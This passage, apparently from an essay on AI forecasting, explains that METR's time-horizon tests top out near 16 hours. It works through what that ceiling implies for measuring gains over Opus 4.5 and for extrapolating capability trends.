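METR's tests also have a ceiling, as SSDF's did for an engine that won nearly every game. In May 2026 METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Sixteen hours is three times Opus 4.5's horizon, a gain of about 1.6 doublings. The largest gain over Opus 4.5 that METR could have measured reliably is therefore worth 312 days on the slowest trend and 141 on the fastest, before subtracting any elapsed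 time. On the slowest trend, a model ten years ahead of Opus 4.5 would have a horizon of about two million hours, or a thousand years of full-time work.
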